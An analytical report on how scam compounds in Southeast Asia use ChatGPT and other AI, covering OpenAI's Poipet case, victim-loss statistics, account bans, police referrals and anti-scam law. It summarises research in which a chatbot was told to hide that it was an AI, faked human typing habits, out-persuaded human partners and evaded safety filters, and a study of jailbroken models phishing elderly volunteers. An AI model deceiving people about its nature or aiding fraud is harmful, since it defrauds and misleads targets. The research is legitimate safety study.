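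He used ChatGPT when a conversation went beyond the script. He posed as a cattle rancher from Texas or a soybean farmer from Alabama, and used ChatGPT to learn local expressions. When a real estate agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular town, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and adapted the answer. "If you miss any point, the realtor will know that you are a scam," he said.

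Two Burmese men who had been in other compounds also told Reuters that they had used ChatGPT. A gang had forced one of them to run romance scams in 2022. He said ChatGPT had transformed his job by letting him court dozens of targets at once with poems and flirtatious messages. It was released at the end of November that year, so he must have started using it almost immediately.

Reuters could not verify all of Okindo's story. The rescue group confirmed that he had been freed, and about a dozen other forced labourers gave Reuters accounts that broadly matched his. This supports his account of captivity better than his claims about ChatGPT, for which the closest corroboration comes from the two Burmese men. OpenAI declined to comment on his account beyond saying that its model refuses requests that break its rules against fraud and that its investigators cut off violators.

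Okindo also called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". He could know what the people around him used, but not what scammers in other compounds used. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a briefing by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, repeats his words as a Reuters finding from interviews with former compound workers. This turned one man's impression into a general finding, much as OpenAI's "hundreds of targets" became hundreds of victims.

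### Reports from Google, Meta and public bodies

Google's best-known case of 2026 involved a different crime, phishing, which uses fake messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or card details. In June, Google sued a suspected Chinese group called Outsider Enterprise, which sold ready-made phishing kits. According to a summary of the lawsuit quoted in Schneier's *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (2026), the group offered nearly 300 templates and taught customers to use Gemini to imitate the websites of companies and public agencies. The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini* adds that members allegedly used Gemini to write code for their own operations.

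These are Google's allegations in a lawsuit, and they don't concern a guarded compound or captive workers. They do show that organised fraudsters use chatbots other than ChatGPT. They also describe another way criminals with little technical skill can benefit from AI, by buying a kit from someone who knows how to use AI.

Meta's count of banned WhatsApp accounts is less informative about AI, because a scammer can run such an account with or without a chatbot.

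The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission quotes the UN Office on Drugs and Crime as saying that AI is "significantly amplifying the scale" of scams, so that one person can defraud as many people as a team once did. Koorimannil's 100 conversations fit that description, but they don't show how many people a worker can persuade to pay.

The commission also judges that scam centres have so far mainly used AI to make human workers more effective, not to replace them, and that the technology has not reduced trafficking. It says gangs also use AI to make job advertisements more realistic, as OpenAI found the Poipet network doing. If AI lets each worker handle more targets, a gang may need fewer captives, but it also has a reason to recruit more if each extra worker brings in more money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that the industry was heading towards scams that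 might not need human workers at all.

The commission also cites a Chinese-language advertisement for "face-swapping" software, which lets scammers look like someone else on a video call. The seller claimed to have installed it at more than 1,000 compounds and promised delivery throughout Cambodia. Amnesty International has confirmed 86 compounds in the country. The seller may have exaggerated, counted each gang's office separately, or included compounds in other countries.

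### What this adds to the Poipet case

Evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's records makes its account of Poipet more believable. Okindo and the Burmese men said they used ChatGPT to write to targets and keep up false identities, and C4ADS found software built for translation and role-play. Koorimannil's beating and Okindo's captivity also show that scam compounds can use forced labour and AI together, as the Poipet chats suggest.

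But this evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was right about the Poipet network's location, size or membership. The four compounds in the Associated Press traffic data are all in Myanmar, as is KK Park, where Okindo worked. The scammers who told C4ADS about the software were in Myanmar and the Philippines. No published name, phone number, web address or wallet connects any of them with Poipet. The three accounts that OpenAI banned after hearing from the reporters have no known connection to Poipet either, and OpenAI said its Poipet lead came from WhatsApp.

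There are also fewer independent sources than publications. The Associated Press and C4ADS worked together, the AI Incident Database summarises their findings, and the commission relies partly on Reuters and OpenAI for its account of ChatGPT's use in the compounds.

The Poipet scammers may have used programs like KT as well as ChatGPT, in which case the accounts OpenAI banned held only part of their work. That could help explain why Koorimannil alone targeted some 50,000 people in a month, while OpenAI estimated that the whole Poipet network might have interacted with hundreds. The two figures also count different things, since most of Koorimannil's targets probably never replied. If the Poipet gang sent its opening messages in bulk with other software, people who ignored them would not appear in its ChatGPT accounts.

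## Does AI make scams more successful?

AI almost certainly lets a scam worker reach more people. Small experiments suggest that it can also win people's trust, sometimes better than a human does. But nobody has published a measurement of how much more money real gangs take by using it.

### Three different effects

A gang's expected monthly takings, like its victims' total losses, equal the number of people it contacts × the share who pay × the average loss per victim.

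AI could raise any of these three numbers. Translation and quick replies let one worker chat with more people. Better messages might persuade a larger share to pay. The average loss might rise because victims trust the scammer for longer, or because translation lets the gang reach people in richer countries.

Suppose a worker contacts 1,000 people a month without AI and 3,000 with it. The numbers are invented.

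| Situation | People contacted | Share who pay | Average loss | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| With AI, only the number contacted changes | 3,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| With AI, but each chat is less convincing | 3,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $12,000 |

In the second row, takings triple although the messages are no more persuasive. Each person contacted still has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a victim, but 15 people lose money instead of five. In the third row, the worker handles the extra chats badly, but the gang still takes more money than it did without AI. Using AI would reduce its takings only if the share of people who pay fell below a third of its old level.

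The best evidence for the first effect comes from the workers. Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. One worker spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT for it. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several targets at once.

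### How much of the work could AI do?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the study those interviews come from, is the most detailed research on this question. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 low-level scammers, five victims, and 30 people in more senior roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

Researchers concluded that 87% of the labour could readily be automated. The figure comes from the staffing of one division in Myanmar with about 300 people. Roughly 261 of them made first contact with targets or built trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats. The other 13% managed the operation, took the money, laundered it or ran the technology.

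The 87% reflects how one division split up its work, and other gangs may do it differently. It also doesn't mean that AI had taken over those jobs. No insider reported a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage or a whole scam.

### The week-long test

To find out whether AI could build trust by itself, the researchers asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic. On the fourth day, for example, the AI partner pretended to have a fever to get sympathy.

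Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would have revealed that a chatbot was writing on WhatsApp, so the program broke long replies into short messages, added delays and small typing errors, and went offline at night. It kept summaries of earlier days, and if a volunteer stopped replying, it assessed whether a friendly check-in would be welcome.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The AI also scored higher for overall trust (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, a difference that large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000. The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and the sense of connection. It also scored higher for reliability and for trust online, but chance could more easily explain those two differences. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages,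 and one described chatting with it as "almost addictive".

Some volunteers doubted that their AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them ended up believing it was. When the program forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the volunteer accepted the apology. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, which the researchers attributed to hindsight. The volunteers also had a much easier question than a scam target does, since they knew that exactly one partner was a machine and had a human to compare it with.

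### Would the same people have paid?

The 46% figure is based on a request to install a free app, so it doesn't show how many people would send money. Installing an app takes a minute and is easy to undo, while a payment might cost someone their savings. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think the request was safe. The request still has some relevance to real scams, because romance-baiting victims often have to install a fake trading app before they can lose money on it.

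The gap between 46% and 18% is also uncertain. Only 22 people finished the study, so the percentages represent about ten people who installed the app when the AI asked and four who did when the human asked. The paper doesn't report how many people installed both apps, which affects how easily chance could explain the gap. A gap this big would occur by chance about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if nobody complied with both.

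The AI and the human also recommended different apps. The AI recommended a productivity app, which it had begun mentioning two days earlier as a friend's project, and the human recommended a puzzle app. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app or the story about the friend.

The human partners came from the lead researcher's university, had six hours of training and took part during their normal work. Captive scammers may have months of practice and face a beating if they fail. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than the study's human partners. The AI beat beginners, so the study can't show whether it would beat the workers it might replace.

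Other limitations could bias the results in either direction. Most of the volunteers had degrees, and the researchers argue that less experienced internet users might be easier to deceive. But the volunteers had promised to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message. The results also exclude the ten of 32 enrolled people who dropped out, whom a real gang would have to count as failures. A week is also short for a scam that can last months, although many gangs hand a target to a senior specialist after gaining some of the target's trust.

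Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes such as forgetting a name. That makes it more plausible that AI can keep up a friendship, but using an app to stand in for a payment is still a problem.

### Would safeguards have stopped the program?

The researchers told their program to hide that it was an AI. They then tested the same instructions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking each model each of five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. None of the 300 answers revealed that the model was an AI, so asking a suspicious new friend whether they are a machine is a poor test.

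The safety filters in the study were no better at recognising the friendly part of a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues (18.8%), but the researchers counted all of these as false alarms because the filter had flagged innocent remarks. In one case it classified a joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The same filter flagged only one of 250 ordinary chats. A false alarm might therefore be a weak sign of a scam, although the scam dialogues may also have triggered more false alarms because they were longer. Each dialogue ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. Gressel and colleagues recommend filters that follow a conversation over time and look for patterns, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money.

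### Experiments with phishing emails

Researchers have also tested AI on phishing, where the target makes one quick decision instead of building a relationship. For an investigation published in September 2025, Reuters (2025) worked with the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding to send AI-written emails to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about emails. One message offered discounts for seniors, and another invited recipients to learn about a fake charity.

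About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5%. This rate is lower than 11% because most volunteers received more than one email. For comparison, Reuters mentions test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their own employees, 5.8% of which worked. That is slightly higher than the 4.5%, which is also a share of emails. But employees and retired people may react differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI emails work better or worse.

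The test had no human-written emails, so it is impossible to tell how much AI added. Reporters had also picked the nine most convincing messages from several dozen, so human judgement contributed to the result. Clicking is only the first step towards losing money. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

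According to Reuters, an earlier study by Heiding found that emails written by ChatGPT could be just as effective as human-written ones at getting university students to click. If so, criminals using ChatGPT deceived the same share of people but gained by producing more emails for less money and effort.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the APWG, an industry group, but the study did not measure clicks. The AI emails drew on public social media posts, so their advantage may have come from the personal details as much as from the writing. Seven of the ten AI emails rated most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. Romantic lures were among the most suspicious types, which may be one reason romance scammers spend weeks on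 conversation first.

### What victims have reported

Evidence from real scams is harder to interpret. The tens of millions of dollars that TRM Labs traced for the Associated Press don't show whether AI made scams more successful, because there was no comparison with similar gangs that didn't use AI-equipped software. The Poipet case doesn't show this either, because its total losses are unknown.

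The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts AI-related complaints separately. In 2025 people filed 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
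| Romance and similar | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| All types | 22,364 | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The average loss in AI-related complaints is about twice the average for all complaints (bottom row). Much of that difference arises because investment scams, which cause unusually large losses, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. When scams of the same type are compared, the AI-related average is 22% higher for investment scams and 24% lower for romance scams.

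Even these smaller differences may have nothing to do with how persuasive AI is. The category depends on what people mention in their complaints. Victims may well mention AI if they saw a fake video of a celebrity, but they usually can't know that a chatbot wrote a well-translated love letter. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may have been involved. The figures therefore probably miss most scams like the Poipet network's.

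### Why rising losses don't settle the matter

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to AARP (2025), an organisation for older Americans. Including unreported fraud, the total could have been as much as $195.9 billion, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Both numbers can be right, because few victims report the fraud. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints service. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) puts the share who report at 2% to 6.7%, based on what law enforcement agencies believe.

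The adjusted total depends heavily on assumptions about who doesn't report their losses. People who lose $200,000 may be more likely to report it than people who lose $40, and if so, multiplying all reported losses by the same number would exaggerate the total. For Americans aged 60 and over, the FTC's estimates for 2024 ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. The $195.9 billion figure is also the top of a range.

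Reported losses have since grown. The FTC counted $15.9 billion for 2025, 27% more than in 2024. The FBI counted $20.9 billion, up 26%, but its total also covers other internet crimes. The FBI's crime centre shares reports with the FTC, so adding the two figures would count some losses twice.

In *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America adjusted FBI data to estimate losses for 2025. Its total is lower than the FTC's highest estimate for 2024, but the methods differ, so this doesn't mean that fraud fell. The group also put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. Its overall total is larger than the FBI's by the same ratio, so the group seems to have assumed that victims report AI-related fraud as often as other fraud, and its estimate adds no separate evidence about AI.

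Reported losses can rise for many reasons, such as more scammers, more people using cryptocurrency, or more victims willing to complain. If the share of losses that people report went from 4.8% to 6.1%, reported losses would grow by 27% without any additional fraud. Reported losses were also rising before ChatGPT existed. The FTC's total went from more than $6 billion in 2021 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only about a month.

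The totals also combine the three factors in the formula. The FTC says much of the long-term growth comes from a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. A few such losses outweigh many small ones, since the median reported loss in 2024 was $497. But in cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to Southeast Asian gangs using forced labour, complaints rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 15%. This could be because AI helped gangs reach more people without getting more from each of them, but it could also be because the gangs hired more workers or because more victims with small losses complained.

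Better evidence would come from a gang's own records. If they showed how many people each worker contacted, how many paid and how much they paid, before and after the worker got access to AI, researchers could estimate the three effects separately. They would still have to allow for other changes at the same time, such as a new script or a new source of phone numbers.

### Using ChatGPT to spot scams

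AI also helps the people scammers target. OpenAI said in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and estimated that this was up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud. For every scam operation covered in the same publication, OpenAI reported seeing ChatGPT help someone recognise the scam.

Counting how often people use ChatGPT to check for scams, and how often scammers use it, doesn't show whether it does more harm than good. Suppose there are 300 checks for every 100 uses by scammers. If one check in ten stops someone from paying $500, the checks save $15,000. If one scam use in 50 leads to a loss of $10,000, the scams cost $20,000, and ChatGPT does more harm than good. But if three checks in 20 prevent a payment, they save $22,500, and it does more good than harm. OpenAI has published none of the figures needed for the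 real calculation, which would also have to exclude checks by people who would never have paid and scams that would have worked without ChatGPT.

The ratio is also uncertain. "Up to" makes three the upper limit. OpenAI may be missing many more uses by scammers than by people checking messages, because a question about whether a message is a scam is easy to recognise, while a scammer's request to translate a compliment looks innocent. OpenAI also did not explain what it counted as one use. If it counted requests, the harmful side would instead look bigger than it is, since a scammer may need 100 translations for one target while a cautious recipient needs a single answer.

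### Would automation reduce the demand for trafficked workers?

So far, AI has mostly made workers more productive, which can give a gang a reason to recruit more of them. A gang would seem to have much less reason to hold captives if a program could do the work of the 261 people who chatted with targets in the Myanmar division.

If AI let each of those workers handle twice as many conversations, the gang could keep up the same number with about 131 workers, or keep all 261 and double the number. As long as each conversation still brought in as much money, the gang would have reason to cut staff only if it ran out of promising targets or phone numbers, or couldn't launder more money.

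If AI can run the conversations alone, a gang would compare the price of the software with the cost of a captive, including recruitment, food, guards and bribes. In interviews from 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The researchers expected falling prices to change this. They also argue that police raids will push gangs towards automation, since software needs no dormitory and is easier to move than hundreds of people.

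Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable, which is stronger than their evidence allows. Their experiment shows that a small team could build a program that keeps up a friendship for a week, but not that the program would earn more than an experienced workforce. Gangs that already make good money may also be slow to change. The researchers themselves expect people to keep control of the final stage, when the victim pays.

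Gangs also make money by ransoming and selling captives, which software can't replace. Some captives do work other than chatting, such as appearing on video calls. A Vietnamese worker described sitting in front of a laptop that altered her face so she could pass as Chinese or Japanese.

Even if automation reduced trafficking, it might increase fraud, because a gang that no longer needed a compound would be harder to find and could contact many more people. Workers already inside compounds might not go free, since a manager who no longer needed them could demand a ransom or sell them to a gang that still relied on human labour.

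## What does banning the accounts achieve, and what does the law require?

Banning a scam gang's accounts interrupts its work and gives other companies information to act on, but gangs often come back. OpenAI acted largely by choice. Laws that require companies to fight scams mostly cover banks, telecoms companies and online platforms, and they apply to only parts of a service like ChatGPT.

### How a lead becomes a ban

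The Poipet case probably involved five steps, and OpenAI has described only some of them.

| Step | What happened | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A signal arrives | WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead | OpenAI said so, but not what the lead contained |
| 2. OpenAI finds a match | Investigators looked for ChatGPT accounts that fitted the lead | Inferred |
| 3. OpenAI groups linked accounts | Investigators looked for other accounts run by the same people | Inferred from the phrase "coordinated network" |
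| 4. OpenAI bans the group | The accounts stopped working | OpenAI said so |
| 5. Signals go back out | Other companies and "relevant authorities" received details | OpenAI said so, but did not name them |

To be useful, WhatsApp's lead must have included something OpenAI could search for in its own records, such as a phone number, an email address or the wording of a message. In a hacking case described by Nimmo and colleagues, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

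One match may lead investigators to only one worker, so they need ways to find the others. In a case involving Korean-language hackers, Nimmo and colleagues noticed that many accounts were active in narrow time windows and that each seemed to stick to one kind of task. Clues like these can mislead. For example, two people using the same hotel's internet connection may be unrelated, and a mistaken link could lead to an innocent person losing their account.

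OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of how the company decides on a ban, though it is mainly about violence. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough violation, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI may handle fraud in much the same way, but it hasn't said whether it did so in this case.

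Companies can pass signals on through several channels. OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud group, in December 2025. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists OpenAI and Meta among the companies that promised in March 2026 to share information about scammers. They are to share it through the Global Signal Exchange, a database of suspicious web addresses, impersonation patterns and similar clues, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. Nobody has said whether the Poipet signals went into it. Signals need to be shared quickly, because a phone number is of little use to another company once the gang has stopped using it.

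### What WhatsApp and OpenAI can each see

WhatsApp encrypts conversations, so it can't normally read them. But it can see that a new account is messaging hundreds of strangers, and it receives copies of recent messages when somebody reports a chat.

OpenAI sees almost the opposite. It can read whatever a scammer pastes into ChatGPT, including the target's replies, and in the Poipet case it could also see forged passports and records of workers' fines. But it can't see whether the scammer sent a message, or to how many people.

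The companies' joint work in 2025 on the Cambodian scooter-rental scam shows why both views help. The BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* reports that the gang used ChatGPT to write instructions for potential victims. According to Security Affairs, ChatGPT also helped with the first WhatsApp messages, but OpenAI, which could check its own records, thought ChatGPT probably hadn't written them. The gang then moved its targets to Telegram, where neither company could follow them.

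WhatsApp bans scam accounts on a much larger scale than OpenAI has reported. It banned 6.8 million in the first half of 2025, or more than 37,000 a day. If the industry had between 300,000 and 500,000 workers, that was about 14 to 23 accounts per worker. The estimate is crude, since neither number is exact and some workers never message anyone, but it suggests that gangs treat WhatsApp accounts as disposable. Meta said it had caught accounts before scam centres could use them, which is good for potential victims but means that many of the banned accounts may never have contacted anyone.

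Meta closed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, according to *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT.

### What a gang loses

A banned worker loses access to saved conversations and persona descriptions, unless the gang kept copies. A ban is most disruptive in the middle of a scam, because a worker who has been using ChatGPT to court someone in German may be unable to read the latest message. A long silence or a change of style could then make the target suspicious. The gang also has to spend time, and perhaps money, on new accounts.

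OpenAI hasn't published any evidence of how the Poipet gang reacted. In the October 2025 case, WhatsApp banned a gang's investment groups, and the gang had to invent an excuse for its targets. The ban clearly caused trouble, but the gang could still reach at least some of those targets.

The length of the interruption depends on how quickly a company finds the accounts and how quickly the gang replaces them. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of the time a gang would be without ChatGPT if this cycle repeated.

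| Days of use before each ban | Gang needs 1 day to return | Gang needs 7 days | Gang needs 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | 7% | 25% |
| 30 | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| 7 | 13% | 50% | 81% |

A ban has little effect on a gang that uses ChatGPT for 90 days and returns the day after it is banned. If OpenAI found the gang after a week and kept it out for a week each time, the gang would be without ChatGPT half the time. Even then it would not lose half its income, because the workers could use another translation tool or target people whose language they speak.

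Banning accounts quickly also means investigators can no longer watch what the gang does with them. A few more weeks of watching might have revealed more names or another group of accounts. But OpenAI would have been knowingly helping scammers defraud people during those weeks, which would be hard to justify unless the police had asked for time and were close to an arrest. ThaiCERT says Britain's planned Online Crime Centre will use chatbots to talk to scammers and collect intelligence on them, which would avoid this problem.

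The other argument for bans is that they cost an AI company little compared with the harm they might prevent. A single retired couple's savings could exceed several days of an investigator's pay. A ban can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't put a gang out of business.

### How scammers come back

As OpenAI noted in October 2025, scammers often restart after a disruption, and large scam centres are especially persistent.

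Even one banned person can be difficult to keep out. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations related to violence. In February 2026, after the user had been publicly named as the perpetrator of a mass shooting, the company discovered a second account belonging to the user. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it had missed this one. A scam gang has many more people who can open accounts, so it should be harder to keep out.

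A determined group can also move to another AI company. Nimmo and colleagues describe a propaganda operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same group. The example also supports publishing threat reports, because OpenAI connected the two operations only after Anthropic published its findings.

Some scammers may not need to switch to another company's AI, since software like KT and CloudSeven can use models from several companies. Di Girolamo also found that a WhatsApp tool in the 007TG suite advertised the transfer of customer data from banned accounts. Its makers evidently expected their customers to be banned.

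A gang can avoid AI companies' monitoring by running a freely available model on its own machines. It would need suitable computers and someone to maintain them, which a gang with 300 workers can probably manage more easily than one in a rented apartment. A modest model may be good enough for translation. A ban is therefore likely to hurt large gangs that mostly use ChatGPT to translate less than small gangs or those that depend on its more advanced features.

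If scam gangs could replace satellite internet kits, which are bulky and have to be shipped to the site, they can presumably replace banned ChatGPT accounts. Starlink said in 2025 that it had cut off 2,500 kits near scam compounds in Myanmar. The Associated Press later reported at least 25 new scam sites in the country, at least 13 of which had used Starlink.

### Why did OpenAI need a tip?

A company that can read the conversations may still need a tip from WhatsApp, because many of the scammers' requests looked like ordinary translation, and even a very good filter has trouble finding a few scammers among a huge number of honest users.

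Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million users and one in 10,000, or 50,000 in total, was a scammer. A filter that caught 90% of the scammers and flagged only one in 1,000 honest users would flag 45,000 scammers and almost 500,000 honest people. Reviewers would have to examine about 12 accounts to find each scammer. If WhatsApp sent a list of suspicious accounts and half of them belonged to scammers, reviewers would have to examine only about two for each scammer.

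The tip therefore saves work and spares many honest people from having a stranger read their chats. But the requests for forged documents should have been easier to spot. OpenAI hasn't said whether it had already flagged any of the accounts behind them when WhatsApp got in touch.

### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI's published rules on notifying the police are about violence. Under the April 2026 policy, the company notifies them when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It doesn't tell third parties about most other bans. The policy sets no threshold for reporting fraud, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI shared signals with the authorities in the Poipet case or what the company would do about a smaller scam.

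OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting threats of violence to the police after the Canadian case. The user was 18 and was suspected of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI had considered telling the police when it banned the account in June 2025 but decided that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. In the February 2026 letter, O'Leary said that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI can report them. She wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

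OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It did not say which countries received them, how many led to charges, or whether the number was rising (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Some of this may appear in a Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI says the report will cover violence and "other community safety issues", which could include scams, but the company has not promised figures on scams.

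Police can also ask OpenAI for information. The company's policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026), requires American authorities to provide a subpoena, court order or similar document for basic account details, and a warrant or equivalent for conversations. Foreign police may have to go through their own government and the American one, which can be slow. There is an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. That could cover a captive facing a beating, but probably not a pensioner about to send her savings to a scammer.

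According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 620 requests for account details, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These requests cover all kinds of cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many involved fraud.

The policy matters for the Poipet workers because evidence may disappear. If police ask, OpenAI will keep records for 90 days and can extend that by another 90. Without a request, it may not keep them. If a worker is prosecuted two years after leaving a compound, the chats showing a growing debt may no longer exist. OpenAI also normally notifies users before giving their data to a government. In a compound, that notice might reach a manager, but the policy allows OpenAI to withhold the notice if sending it could put someone in danger.

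### The cost to privacy

Finding scammers this way requires software to scan people's chats and employees to read some of them. Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism reported that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and must keep what they read confidential. That reduces the risk of leaks, but someone who discussed a divorce or an illness may still object to anyone at the company reading that chat.

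A report can also do serious harm to someone who turns out to be innocent. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says the man is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

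If the accusation is true, the report may have saved a child's life. The lawyer's complaint still matters, though, and it applies to scams too. Police who saw only a worker's request to translate a love message could not tell whether it was part of a fraud or whether the worker was being held captive.

Privacy makes it harder to decide when to report suspected fraud than suspected murder, because fraud is much more common and usually less urgent. If OpenAI reported every conversation that might be part of a scam, it would send police many love letters that had nothing to do with fraud. It would be sensible to set a higher threshold for sending police someone's conversations than for sharing a phone number that has already appeared in several complaints.

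### Laws outside the United States

The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that require companies to do more against scams or face financial penalties. The main rules were not written with chatbots in mind.

| Place | Main rules | Who has duties | Do they reach a chatbot maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023; bank refund rules from October 2024 | Search engines and services where users see each other's content; banks and other payment firms | Partly, through features such as web search |
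| European Union | Digital Services Act 2022; payment rules agreed in November 2025 | Online platforms and search engines; banks and other payment firms | Partly, but how far is unsettled |
| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 | Banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms | Not in the first group of industries chosen |
| Singapore | Online Criminal Harms Act 2023; Shared Responsibility Framework from December 2024 | Online services chosen by the government; banks and telecoms companies | Only if the authorities choose to include it |

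The British Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it, fits the Poipet case poorly because its duties mostly concern illegal material that people might come across while using a service. A target would have received the fraudulent message on WhatsApp or Telegram, which have duties under the Act. But the scammer wrote the message in a private ChatGPT conversation that the target never saw. ChatGPT's web search is different because it could lead a user to a fake investment site.

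OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it evidently accepts that at least some of its services have duties under it. It is less clear what the Act requires when a chatbot helps someone write a message that will appear somewhere else. The payment rules that EU negotiators agreed in 2025 are aimed at banks and platforms. Under these rules, a platform that ignored a warning about fraudulent content could have to repay a bank that had refunded the victim.

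Australia's law goes furthest in treating scams as a problem that runs through several industries. It requires companies to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government chose to cover banks, telecoms companies, social media, messaging and search advertising first. It could add other industries later, including AI companies, without writing a new law.

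Refund rules also miss many scams like those run from Poipet. British banks must refund most people whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000, but only for transfers between UK accounts. The rules often don't cover someone who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a gang's wallet. Singapore's framework makes banks and telecoms companies pay for some phishing losses when they fail in their duties, but it doesn't cover a victim who knowingly sent money to a scammer posing as a romantic partner.

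### The American approach

The United States relies mainly on criminal investigations and voluntary help from companies. The Justice Department launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to pursue the leaders of Southeast Asian compounds, seize their money and cut them off from American technology. In March 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to prioritize online fraud but gave no instructions to AI companies.

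The Strike Force's largest joint effort with companies was "Disruption Week" in May 2026. Federal investigators gave companies information about specific targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies looked for the same scammers in their own systems. IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), a press release, says repeatedly that the companies acted voluntarily. It names nine participants, including Meta, Google and the owner of Starlink. OpenAI is not among them, though the list may be incomplete.

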